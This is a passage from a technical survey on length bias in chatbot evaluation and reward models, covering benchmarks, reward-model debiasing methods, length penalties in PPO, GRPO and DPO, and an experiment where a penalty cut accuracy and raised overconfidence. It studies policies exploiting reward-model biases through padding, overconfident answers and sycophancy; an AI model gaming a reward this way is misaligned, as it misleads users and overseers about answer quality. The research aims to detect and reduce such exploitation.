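Their sample includes older models such as Phi-3, which produced a lot of irrelevant text, so the 18% may not hold for current systems. They also found that asking for only the minimal answer cut length by up to 88% and improved quality, which they measured by overlap in wording with a reference answer that was usually short. Extra words lower that score even when they are useful, so a higher score doesn't show that readers lost nothing.

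Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, avoid part of this problem by choosing prompts for which a short answer is enough. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 such prompts, each with the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. For a question asking for the largest planet in the solar system, that answer is "Jupiter". The score is how many characters longer the model's response is than that answer, or zero if the response is shorter.

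The 76 models tested differed more than tenfold in typical excess length. The least verbose was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, so greater ability does not require unnecessary text. The excess also varied by type of prompt. GPT-5.2 typically added 190 characters to replies to unclear messages, 50 to factual answers and 21 to answers to one-line coding tasks.

YapBench does not check whether answers are correct, so a blank response would get a perfect score. It also cannot show whether a model writes enough when a task needs detail. Borisov and colleagues plan to add such tasks as a control.

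### What readers say they want

Readers' stated preferences also depend on the task. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which people often preferred short answers for simple tasks, and Sharmin and colleagues cite several studies in which learners preferred feedback of a few sentences.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a study in which 11 participants tended to scan one system's long answers to health questions for the relevant parts, whereas participants in an earlier study more often read whole answers. Yet when asked about length, the 11 participants tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers. They may have liked having the detail available without needing to read all of it. A vote for the longer answer therefore does not show that the voter read the extra text, or that the text was correct.

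When answers can be checked, they can be judged by accuracy instead of preference. DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compares small models that answer questions about images. Ordinary wordiness did not improve accuracy in any of eight areas of ability. Step-by-step reasoning was more accurate than concise answers in four areas for models with 2 billion parameters, but in only one for models with 4 billion. DatologyAI develops methods for training models to be concise, so it has an interest in this result.

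One of its comparisons shows how closely length and ability can be tied. Qwen3.5-4B wrote 1,284 tokens on average and was 70.4% accurate, while DatologyAI's model of the same size wrote about 30 and was 69.1% accurate. The two length distributions overlapped by only 2.2%, so the researchers could not compare the models at equal length. Limiting Qwen to 30 tokens would in effect test a model that does not reason in writing.

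### Style or part of the answer

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a matter of style whose effect on scores a benchmark should remove. They want a score to reflect content, and to measure the model rather than the prompt it is given. They also argue that length may predict human preferences well at first, but less well once developers optimise for the benchmark, because models can then add words without adding the content that used to come with them.

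Stiennon and colleagues also corrected for length, but they treat the target length as an implicit part of the task. The better length for a summary depends on how much a reader values coverage over conciseness. Hu and colleagues go further and count the amount of information in an answer as part of its quality.

These positions are more compatible than they look. The incentive argument holds even if longer answers are better on average today, because a score that rewards length rewards useless words as well as useful ones. Rater bias doesn't defeat the objection to length control, since some of the quality raters reward is real. The evidence favours the incentive argument for simple factual questions, where the extra text is mostly waste, and the objection to length control for summaries that omit key points.

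Length control has another drawback that neither argument covers. Comparing responses at equal length gives a model no credit for its skill at choosing when to answer in one word and when to write a page.

### Testing with length instructions

Explicit length instructions make it possible to measure that skill separately. The evaluator asks both models to answer the same prompts at several set lengths and once with no instruction. The measure should be something that length alone cannot improve, such as whether readers can complete a task with the answer's help. In a hypothetical test, the share of readers who succeed might look like this:

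| Requested length | Reference model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 55% | 56% |
| 150 words | 70% | 71% |
| 450 words | 64% | 63% |
| No instruction | 60% (writes 75 words) | 71% (writes 160 words) |

The trained model is hardly better at any set length, so a length-controlled comparison would show almost no improvement. But readers do much better with the answers it writes when no length is set, because it has learned to write about as much as they need. If it wrote 450 words by default, the same table would show that training had made its answers too long. The best length will differ between kinds of prompt, so each kind needs its own table.

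The test works only if the models roughly follow the length instructions. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked small open models for summaries of 100 to 400 tokens. Qwen3-8B missed the target by 52 tokens on average and Llama 3.1 8B by 109, and the errors grew with the requested length. Llama did much better when the target was given in words, missing by 33 words on average, so the choice of unit can matter.

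Xiao and colleagues reduced the errors by inserting a running count at the end of each sentence. This cut Qwen's average error to 23 tokens, while a judge model's quality score fell from 4.96 to 4.84. On open-ended questions, however, models with the running count sometimes reached the target length but gave a worse answer. Further fine-tuning largely solved this, but an evaluator testing finished models cannot retrain them. A range such as 120 to 180 words is therefore safer than an exact target, and the evaluator should report the actual lengths of the answers.

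## Training methods that restrain length

A developer can restrain length by changing the preference data, the reward model or the optimisation. Changing the data means training a new reward model and then a new policy, while adding a length penalty during optimisation means retraining only the policy. Researchers developed most of the basic methods in 2023 and 2024 on models that are now old. Later work still uses several of them as baselines, and some newer methods correct a finished reward model without retraining it.

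### Changing the preference data

Balancing the preference data removes the length imbalance from the labels, so that the longer answer is the chosen one only half of the time. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers, in bins 10 tokens wide, and discarded pairs until each bin had as many as its opposite. For example, if the chosen answer was 20 tokens longer in 900 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 700, they would drop 200 of the 900.

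Random-pair augmentation adds training pairs in which a prompt's rejected answer is labeled as preferred to an answer written for a different prompt, so the reward model has to account for whether an answer fits the prompt. This probably also counteracts length bias, because the off-topic answer is one that raters chose for its own prompt, and chosen answers tend to be longer than rejected ones.

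Singhal and colleagues also tried training reward models only on pairs where an earlier reward model's predictions had low confidence. This kept roughly half of the data. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, followed by its within-prompt correlation between reward and length.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
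| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Random pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

Balancing should reduce accuracy somewhat if the held-out pairs still favour longer answers, because the reward model stops using a cue that works on those pairs. But 52.6% on WebGPT is barely better than guessing, so that reward model had learned little besides length. Random pairs roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT without reducing accuracy on any dataset.

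The next table shows the results of PPO with these reward models. Each cell gives the policy's average answer length in tokens and its win rate against standard PPO, as judged by simulated raters.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs (standard PPO) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Balanced by length | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Random pairs added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
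| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

Balancing worked very well on Stack Exchange, where the policy's answers were shorter than the reference model's 203 tokens but still beat standard PPO's much longer ones. Singhal and colleagues suggest that this dataset had other features that were easy to learn. However, no data method helped on all three datasets. In 2024, Hou and colleagues balanced their data for ChatGLM, but answers still got longer in three of their four runs.

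Reward models do seem to make little use of the prompt, which is a reason to train them on random pairs. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, replaced the prompts in a test set with the words "empty prompt" or with prompts from other examples. A reward model based on Qwen2-1.5B agreed with the human label in 63.9% of pairs with the real prompts, 64.1% with the empty ones and 64.4% with the wrong ones. Across six reward models, the preferred answer stayed the same in more than 85% of cases when the prompt was replaced.

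Counterfactual pairs target length more precisely. A developer can hold the content fixed and change the length, for example by padding an answer and labelling the original as at least as good, so that the labels don't reward added length alone. The developer can also change the content while holding the length fixed, for example by inserting a mistake, so that length doesn't help predict the label.

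Liu and colleagues tested a form of this as a baseline for their own method. They rewrote answers to change one attribute at a time, such as length or confidence, mixed these pairs with ordinary preference data, and used the mixture to further train five existing reward models. Average accuracy rose by 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 points on three benchmarks that test for surface biases, though one of the five models got worse on two of the benchmarks. RRM, which augments the data according to a causal model of preferences, gained 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points. Counterfactual pairs also need a language model to rewrite the answers, and any clumsy phrasing it adds is another feature that reward models can use to predict the label.

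### Training the reward model to separate length from quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two outputs, or heads. One head learns to track length, the other learns to avoid it, and the developer discards the length head before training the policy. During reward-model training, the sum of the two heads has to explain the preferences:

$$L_R = -\log\sigma\big(r_Q(x,y_c)+r_L(x,y_c)-r_Q(x,y_r)-r_L(x,y_r)\big)$$

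Here *r*<sub>Q</sub> is the quality head's score and *r*<sub>L</sub> the length head's. A second loss assigns the heads their roles:

$$L_L = |\rho(r_Q,\ell)| - \rho(r_L,\ell)$$

where *ρ* is the Pearson correlation over a batch of answers and *ℓ* is length in tokens. This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head has no correlation with length and the length head has a perfect one. A third loss pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards a right angle, so that they read different information from the model's internal representation. The extra head costs almost nothing to run, but the developer has to train a new reward model.

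On OpenAssistant, a set of human-ranked conversations, the quality head's correlation with length was −0.03, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary reward model, as Chen and colleagues report. Overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Splitting the test pairs by length gives a less favourable picture:

| Reward model | Accuracy when the chosen answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|
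| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still chose it less than half the time, probably because its loss measures correlation over a batch that mixes many prompts. A reward model can show no correlation with length across the batch and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

ODIN nevertheless produced better policies. For each method, Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and compared the best GPT-4 scores at each average length. At 210 tokens and above, ODIN's best scores were higher than those from ordinary reward models, even though the ordinary models were combined with length penalties and reward clipping and tuned more extensively. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's answers to those from policies trained with a length penalty when the average lengths were about equal.

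#### Fitting a curve

ODIN's loss removes only a straight-line relationship. If the reward rises up to 100 tokens and then falls, the correlation can be zero even though the reward depends heavily on length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, therefore learn the shape of the relationship first:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, including its length bias.
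2. Train a small network that sees only an answer's length and tries to predict the reward.
3. Continue training the reward model on preferences, with an added loss that penalises any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions.
4. Alternate between the two models every eight steps, so that the small network keeps up as the bias changes.

The fitted curve for length bias rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. A constant penalty per token cannot match that shape, because a penalty large enough to cancel the bias among short answers over-penalises long ones.

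Zhao and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary reward model, a length penalty and ODIN. They used each reward model to relabel 8,000 preference pairs, then trained a policy on each set of labels with DPO. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with win rates measured against the supervised model.

| Reward model | Accuracy, chosen answer longer | Accuracy, chosen answer shorter | Tokens after DPO | Length-controlled win rate |
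|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

The fitted curve narrowed the accuracy gap from 24 points to 8, while ODIN narrowed it only to 19. The fitted curve also gave the shortest answers and the highest win rate. The same was true on Gemma 2 9B, but there its win rate was only 1.5 points higher than ODIN's. Zhao and colleagues did not test PPO, in which a policy could move to lengths that were rare in the small network's training data.

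They also acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer detailed answers, so the ideal correlation between reward and length may not be zero. This is a problem for ODIN too, because both methods remove whatever part of quality correlates with length.

Another method targets statistical dependence in general. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.468 between reward and length on the benchmark RM-Bench, the lowest of the methods it compares. That is still high, so the choice of test data affects how successful a correction looks.

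#### Teaching the reward model about length limits

Cai and colleagues try to make the reward model account for length instead of ignoring it. They found that ordinary reward models, despite their length bias, were no better than chance at identifying which of two answers obeyed a length limit in the prompt. Training directly on prompts with length limits fixed this but made the reward models worse at judging content.

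Their solution compares two prompts for one answer, instead of two answers to one prompt. Suppose the prompt asks how vaccines work, the chosen answer has 120 words and the rejected one has 180. Adding "in 100 words or less" to the prompt creates a limit that the chosen answer breaks, so the chosen answer should score higher with the plain prompt. Adding "in 200 words or less" creates a limit that the rejected answer meets, so the rejected answer should score higher with the limit than without it. The loss is

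$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x_{\text{broken}},y_c)\big)\;-\;\lambda\log\sigma\big(r(x_{\text{met}},y_r)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where *x*<sub>broken</sub> and *x*<sub>met</sub> are the prompts with the added limits and *λ* balances the two terms. Each comparison uses the same answer twice, so the reward model cannot succeed just by preferring long answers. It still learns from the human labels, because the loss raises the chosen answer's reward for the plain prompt and lowers the rejected answer's.

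Cai and colleagues report that the method improves judgements of content and adherence to length limits, and they use the same idea in a version of DPO. The method suits products whose users often ask for a particular length. A program can add the length limits automatically, but each preference pair becomes two training comparisons.

### Correcting a finished reward model

Many developers use a reward model that someone else trained. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct its scores without retraining it. They estimate the average reward at each length and subtract it:

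$$\text{corrected gap} = \big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big) - \big(\bar r(\ell_1)-\bar r(\ell_2)\big)$$

Here *r̄*(*ℓ*) is the average reward of answers about *ℓ* tokens long. Suppose a 200-token answer scores 1.8 and a 100-token answer scores 1.5, while the averages for those lengths are 1.6 and 1.1. The corrected gap is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the shorter answer ranks higher, because it is 0.4 above the average for its length and the longer one is only 0.2 above.

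A plain average requires choosing how close in length an answer must be to be included. Huang and colleagues prefer to fit a local regression, which gives nearby lengths more weight and reduces the influence of outliers. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred scored answers are enough to fit the curve.

On the benchmark RewardBench, local regression with a small length penalty raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. In the worst case, accuracy fell by about one point. Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores, without the penalty, to choose the preference pairs for DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, with average lengths in characters in brackets.

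| Policy and reward model | Original rewards | Length penalty | Local regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 41.8% (2,404) | 50.0% (1,989) | 51.4% (1,867) |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 41.0% (2,438) | 48.4% (1,996) | 50.5% (1,858) |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 62.8% (2,365) | 67.5% (1,491) | 69.5% (1,798) |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 63.2% (2,106) | 66.3% (1,426) | 70.5% (1,780) |

Before DPO, Llama's answers averaged 1,967 characters and Gemma's 1,521, so local regression removed all of the growth for Llama and most of it for Gemma. The simple penalty of 0.001 per character achieved between 42% and 85% of the improvement in win rate. Because reward models use different scales, the same penalty does not work equally well for all of them. For Eurus-RM-7b, it had no measurable effect on how far a request for brief or verbose answers could shift the scores, while local regression reduced that shift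 by about two-thirds.

The method assumes that long answers are on average no better than short ones. If they are better, it also removes credit for real quality. Huang and colleagues therefore offer a setting that removes only part of the estimated bias.

A single curve of reward against length, fitted to answers from many prompts, can slope upwards even if length never affects the choice between two answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the curve would then create a preference for the shorter answer. The newer Skywork reward models are at risk of this because their scores rise with length across prompts but hardly at all within one. *Reward Bias Substitution* therefore retests the method within prompts, using best-of-*n* selection. A simple precaution is to subtract each prompt's average reward and average length before fitting the curve.

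#### Editing the reward model's internals

*One Bias After Another* trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the reward model's internal activations, and uses it to remove the direction associated with length. The correction can also reduce a bias against long answers. Skywork-Llama-8B penalises verbose answers too much, and removing the direction raised its pooled correlation with length slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305.

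Liu and colleagues' BiasReducer edits only the last layer, which computes the reward as a weighted sum of the model's internal features. It first trains a small encoder to recognise attributes such as length, confidence and flattery. For each attribute, it then finds the direction *C* in which the internal features vary with that attribute, and reduces the part of the reward weights *w* that points that way:

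$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

With *λ* = 1, the edited weights are completely insensitive to that direction. BiasReducer picks the *λ* that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly they affect the scores and applies only the most relevant edits. Choosing the edits requires answers but no preference labels, and 100 examples led to the same choice as the full dataset in 89% of trials.

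Editing five reward models raised their average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on the three bias benchmarks, more than retraining with either RRM or counterfactual pairs did. On the Arena pairs in which style conflicts with the voters' choice, editing raised average accuracy from 33% to 51%. The edited models therefore no longer had a strong tendency to choose the wrong response on these pairs, but their accuracy was still close to chance.

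Liu and colleagues then trained two policies with GRPO, one with the original 7B Mistral reward model and one with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the policies' answers from 1 to 10.

| Policy | Before training | Original reward model | Edited reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 274 words, quality 4.24 | 331 words, quality 4.29 | 285 words, quality 4.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 301 words, quality 3.85 | 318 words, quality 4.02 | 291 words, quality 4.01 |

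The edit removed most of the growth in length for Qwen and all of it for Llama, with no meaningful loss of judged quality. These runs used only one reward model, and the edit covered attributes besides length, so they do not show what editing length alone would achieve.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) makes a similar correction while the reward model is scoring. The correction covers length, paragraphs, overlapping text, exclamation marks and bold type. According to the paper, it may work less well for other biases, or when a bias is spread widely through the model.

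### Restraining length during reinforcement learning

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount *α* from the reward for each token, so the policy maximises *r* − *αℓ* instead of *r*. If the reward model adds *c* for each extra token, the penalty changes the best policy's tilt towards long answers from *c*/β to (*c* − *α*)/β. In the earlier gamma-shaped example, *c* was 0.002 and β was 0.1, and the mean length doubled from 100 to 200 tokens. With *α* at 0.001, the mean would rise only to 133 tokens, and with *α* at 0.002 it would stay at 100. At 0.003 the penalty would overcorrect and reduce the mean to 80.

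The penalty that cancels the linear part of the bias is the slope of reward on length among answers to the same prompt:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell,r)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$$

This slope changes as the policy moves to new lengths. Chen and colleagues therefore gave up on computing it and tuned *α* by hand. Their penalty improved scores at a given length, but less than ODIN did.

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tested four changes to PPO: a length penalty, a larger KL weight, leaving long answers out of training, and rescaling the rewards. The penalty replaced the reward *r* with *r* + (1 − *ℓ*/*N*)*s*, where *ℓ* is the answer's length, *N* is a length that answers should not exceed, and *s* is the recent standard deviation of the rewards. The table's cells give the average length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO.

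| Change to PPO | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| KL weight tripled | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Long answers left out | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Rewards rescaled | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |

"Failed" means the reward did not rise during training. The changes usually shortened answers, but all lowered the reward, and none brought length back to the reference model's level. The failures are more informative than the losses in win rate, which may partly reflect the simulated raters' own length bias. With these reward models, a policy that could not gain reward from length sometimes did not raise its reward in any other way.

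Singhal and colleagues left long answers out of training instead of penalizing them. They replaced every answer above a length threshold with another from the same batch, so training neither encouraged nor discouraged the long ones. The policy also learned nothing from long answers that were good.

Rescaling the rewards changes the effective KL weight. It subtracts the average reward, which has no effect on the best policy, and divides by the standard deviation *s*. Maximising *r*/*s* minus β times the KL divergence gives the same policy as maximising *r* with a KL weight of *s*β. Rescaling therefore strengthens the restraint when *s* is greater than 1 and weakens it when *s* is less than 1.

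Chen and colleagues tried several other settings. A tighter limit on PPO's updates raised the best scores by about 2.5 points at a given length. Capping very high and very low rewards also helped, but a cap that was too tight stopped the policy from learning. Reusing older answers for more updates made responses longer. These settings interacted so strongly that the researchers could not give a simple rule for tuning them.

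More recent work has had much better results from adjusting the reward during training. Li and colleagues' Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), designed for GRPO, rescales each answer's reward relative to the other answers in its group. It raised Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard from 77.2 to 92.8 while answers grew only from 1,171 tokens to 1,178, whereas standard GRPO doubled their length. Length under GR³ rose and then fell, which Li and colleagues interpret as the policy improving its answers first and removing the excess later. NVIDIA's adjustment for brevity in Nemotron 3 Nano also suggests that a policy can now learn despite a length penalty.

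The reward models probably explain much of the difference from 2023. Li and colleagues used one from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose scores for responses to the same prompt hardly depend on length, so the policy had plenty besides length to learn from.

### Adding length to the DPO loss

DPO has no reward to subtract a length penalty from, but Park and colleagues showed that the penalty can go into the loss. The derivation follows the same steps as ordinary DPO's.

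1. Start with the KL-penalised objective, and replace the reward *r*(*x*, *y*) with *r*(*x*, *y*) − *αℓ*(*y*), where *ℓ*(*y*) is the answer's length in tokens.

2. The best policy has the same form as before, with the penalised reward in the exponent:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\alpha\,\ell(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

3. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

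$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\alpha\,\ell(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

4. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. The term with *Z*(*x*) is the same for both answers and cancels, which leaves the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}+\alpha\big(\ell(y_c)-\ell(y_r)\big)\right)$$

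The last term changes only how much the policy learns from each pair, because the policy cannot change the lengths of answers in a fixed dataset. A longer chosen answer lowers the loss and so weakens the update. When training starts, both log ratios are zero, and the strength of the update is proportional to *σ*(−*α*(*ℓ*(*y*<sub>c</sub>) − *ℓ*(*y*<sub>r</sub>))). With *α* = 0.01, this is 0.27 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, 0.5 if the answers are equally long, and 0.73 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter. With a 100-token difference, the policy therefore learns almost three times as much from a preference for the shorter answer as from a preference for the longer one.

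Park and colleagues compared policies whose answers had the same average length, some trained with the length penalty and some with ordinary DPO at β = 0.5. With GPT-4 as judge, the penalised policies' win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. These policies also had a smaller β, which let them move further from the reference model, and the penalty kept this from making their answers longer.

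Comparing policies with the same β gives a more modest result. The penalty made answers much shorter, but there was no statistically significant change in win rate, which rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries. In one dialogue run, the regularised policy finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. These 2024 tests covered one small model. The paper also gives inconsistent values of *α* for summaries, from 0.05 to 0.5, so a developer should tune it rather than copy a published value.

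The new loss requires no extra model or data, but it still sums log-probabilities over tokens, which is one reason DPO favours longer answers. In the earlier example, training raised every token's log-probability by 0.01, which widened the gap between a 200-token chosen answer and a 100-token rejected one by 2 − 1 = 1. Three other methods change the sums.

- SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. Both answers then gain 0.01 and the gap does not change. As Zhao and colleagues note, SimPO also drops the reference model and requires the chosen answer to win by a set margin.
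- LD-DPO counts tokens fully up to the length of the shorter answer and gives the rest a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.5, the chosen answer gains 1.5 and the gap widens by 0.5. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO.
- SamPO compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers, so both gain 1 and the gap does not change.

SimPO's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\ell(y_c)}\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{\ell(y_r)}\log\pi(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

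where *γ* is the margin. Dividing by length removes the automatic advantage of having more tokens, but it does not correct labels that favour longer answers. Without a reference model, nothing in the loss directly keeps the policy close to its starting point either. LD-DPO is easier to adjust gradually, because its weight can range from full correction to none.

### What to try first

| Method | What the developer has to run | Strongest result | Main weakness |
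|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced pairs | New reward model and policy | 148-token answers beat 257-token ones on Stack Exchange | The reward model may learn very little |
| Random pairs | New reward model and policy | Correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT at no cost in accuracy | Answers can still get longer |
| ODIN | New reward model and policy | Better scores than a length penalty at equal length | Much of the bias within pairs remains |
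| Fitted curve | New reward model, small network and policy | Accuracy gap fell from 24 points to 8 | No PPO test |
| Response-conditioned training | New reward model and policy | Obeys length limits while judging content better | Twice as many comparisons |
| Post-hoc calibration | Seconds of computing, then a new policy | Length-controlled win rate rose by 7 to 10 points | Can remove useful length or overcorrect within prompts |
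| BiasReducer | Small encoder, then a new policy | Removed most or all growth in two GRPO runs | Only one reward model tested in training |
| Length penalty | New policy | Up to 85% of the gain from calibration | The right strength depends on the reward scale |
| GR³ | New policy | Large gain in score with almost no growth | Works on groups of answers, as in GRPO |
| Larger KL weight | New policy | Halved length on WebGPT | Restrains everything the policy learns |
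| Length-regularised DPO | New DPO run | Win rates 15% to 20% higher at equal length | Evidence from one small model |

The first step is to measure the reward model's length preference within prompts, on prompts like those planned for training. If the preference is clear, post-hoc calibration takes the fewest resources to apply, provided the developer fits the curve within prompts. If the correlation between length and reward is close to zero, there is little bias to subtract, and a correction could create a preference for short answers. The policy may still lengthen its answers over a long training run, as Qwen3 did with a Skywork reward model. In that case, GR³ or a small length penalty is the better choice.

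For DPO, the choice of method depends on where the preference labels come from. A developer who labels pairs with a reward model can calibrate its scores before labelling and leave the DPO loss unchanged. With human labels, length-regularised DPO is the simplest option. Three or four values of *α*, including zero, are enough for a first test on a small model.

Retraining the reward model makes sense when these corrections leave a large accuracy gap between pairs whose chosen answer is longer and pairs whose chosen answer is shorter. Only two of the methods have been compared directly, and the fitted curve gave better results. Random pairs are easy to add. Balancing is worth trying if the dataset is large enough to lose some pairs. If accuracy then falls almost to 50%, as it did on WebGPT, the reward model can learn little from the labels besides length, and the developer needs better preference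 data.

Applying one correction at a time is safer. Huang and colleagues' combination of local regression and a length penalty did best on RewardBench. But when they used reward models to rank chatbots, adding the penalty usually made the scores more sensitive to requests for brief or verbose answers. For one reward model, sensitivity rose from 9.0% to 25.6%.

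## Checking that a length correction worked

A length correction lowers the reward for long answers, so shorter answers are expected. The drop in length does not show whether the policy cut only padding or also facts, warnings or admissions of doubt. A better score on a reward model benchmark is also weak evidence that the correction worked, because these benchmarks use a fixed set of answers and the trained policy will write different ones.

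A correction can fail if the policy gives up one unwanted feature but moves towards another. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a training experiment in which this happened, and proves that tests on fixed answers alone cannot rule it out.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

The researchers used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, for 600 steps on prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus a length penalty:

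$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\ell(y)}{100}$$

Here *ℓ* is the answer's length in tokens. The researchers set *λ* to 0, 4 or 8, so an extra 100 tokens lowered the reward by that many points. They trained four policies at each setting, with different random seeds, and kept β at 0.02.

They then asked each policy 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, which require free-form answers, and had it state the probability that each answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers against the known correct ones. They also asked 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. To test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the researchers challenged each policy's answers and counted how often it abandoned a correct one.

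| Measure | Before training | *λ* = 0 | *λ* = 4 | *λ* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

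Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the policy states a higher confidence for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means its stated confidence does not help tell correct answers from wrong ones.

Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the later changes. With *λ* at 8, the policy's accuracy was 15 points lower and its stated confidence 4 points higher than without a penalty, so most of the increase in overconfidence came from lost accuracy. Rescaling the stated probabilities would not restore accuracy or affect AUROC, because it changes neither the answers nor the order of the probabilities. The changes in sycophancy were not statistically significant.

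An evaluator who checked only length and MMLU would have seen shorter answers with no loss of accuracy and called the penalty a success.

The size of the harm is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the 41% accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. Each policy answered 1,000 questions, so most of that width must come from differences between the four training runs. The experiment also covers only one starting model, one reward model and one set of prompts.

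The penalties were large compared with the problem. Without one, answers grew by only 12 tokens, and this reward model's scores hardly depend on length among answers to the same prompt. With *λ* set to 4, answers were already slightly shorter than before training, and the losses could still be due to chance. The harm was clear only at 8, where answers were 22 tokens shorter than before training. The experiment therefore shows what an excessive penalty can do, but it is weaker evidence about one that matches the bias. NVIDIA's adjustment for brevity in Nemotron 3 Nano showed that harm is not inevitable.

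### Why other features change

An answer's length tends to vary with its other features. For example, models can write more when they are unsure, because hedges take up words. Reward models often score hedged answers lower, and *One Bias After Another* finds that a bias towards overconfident answers persists in current ones. A length penalty adds to the policy's incentive to drop hedges.

The covariance rule that predicts changes in length also works for other features. If a correction subtracts *α* from the reward for each token, the average of a feature *f* changes by roughly

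$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f)$$

where the covariance is taken over answers to the same prompt. Suppose longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.4. A correction that shortens answers by one standard deviation then raises confidence by 0.4 standard deviations.

This formula does not include the reward model's own preference for confidence. Confidence can rise just because the shorter answers were already more confident. If the reward model also favours confidence, the policy may learn to sound surer than any of its earlier answers did. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes the result as pressure moving from length to confidence, but the experiment did not test this directly. Regressing reward on stated confidence across the trained policy's answers to the same prompt, with length held fixed, would help to separate the two explanations.

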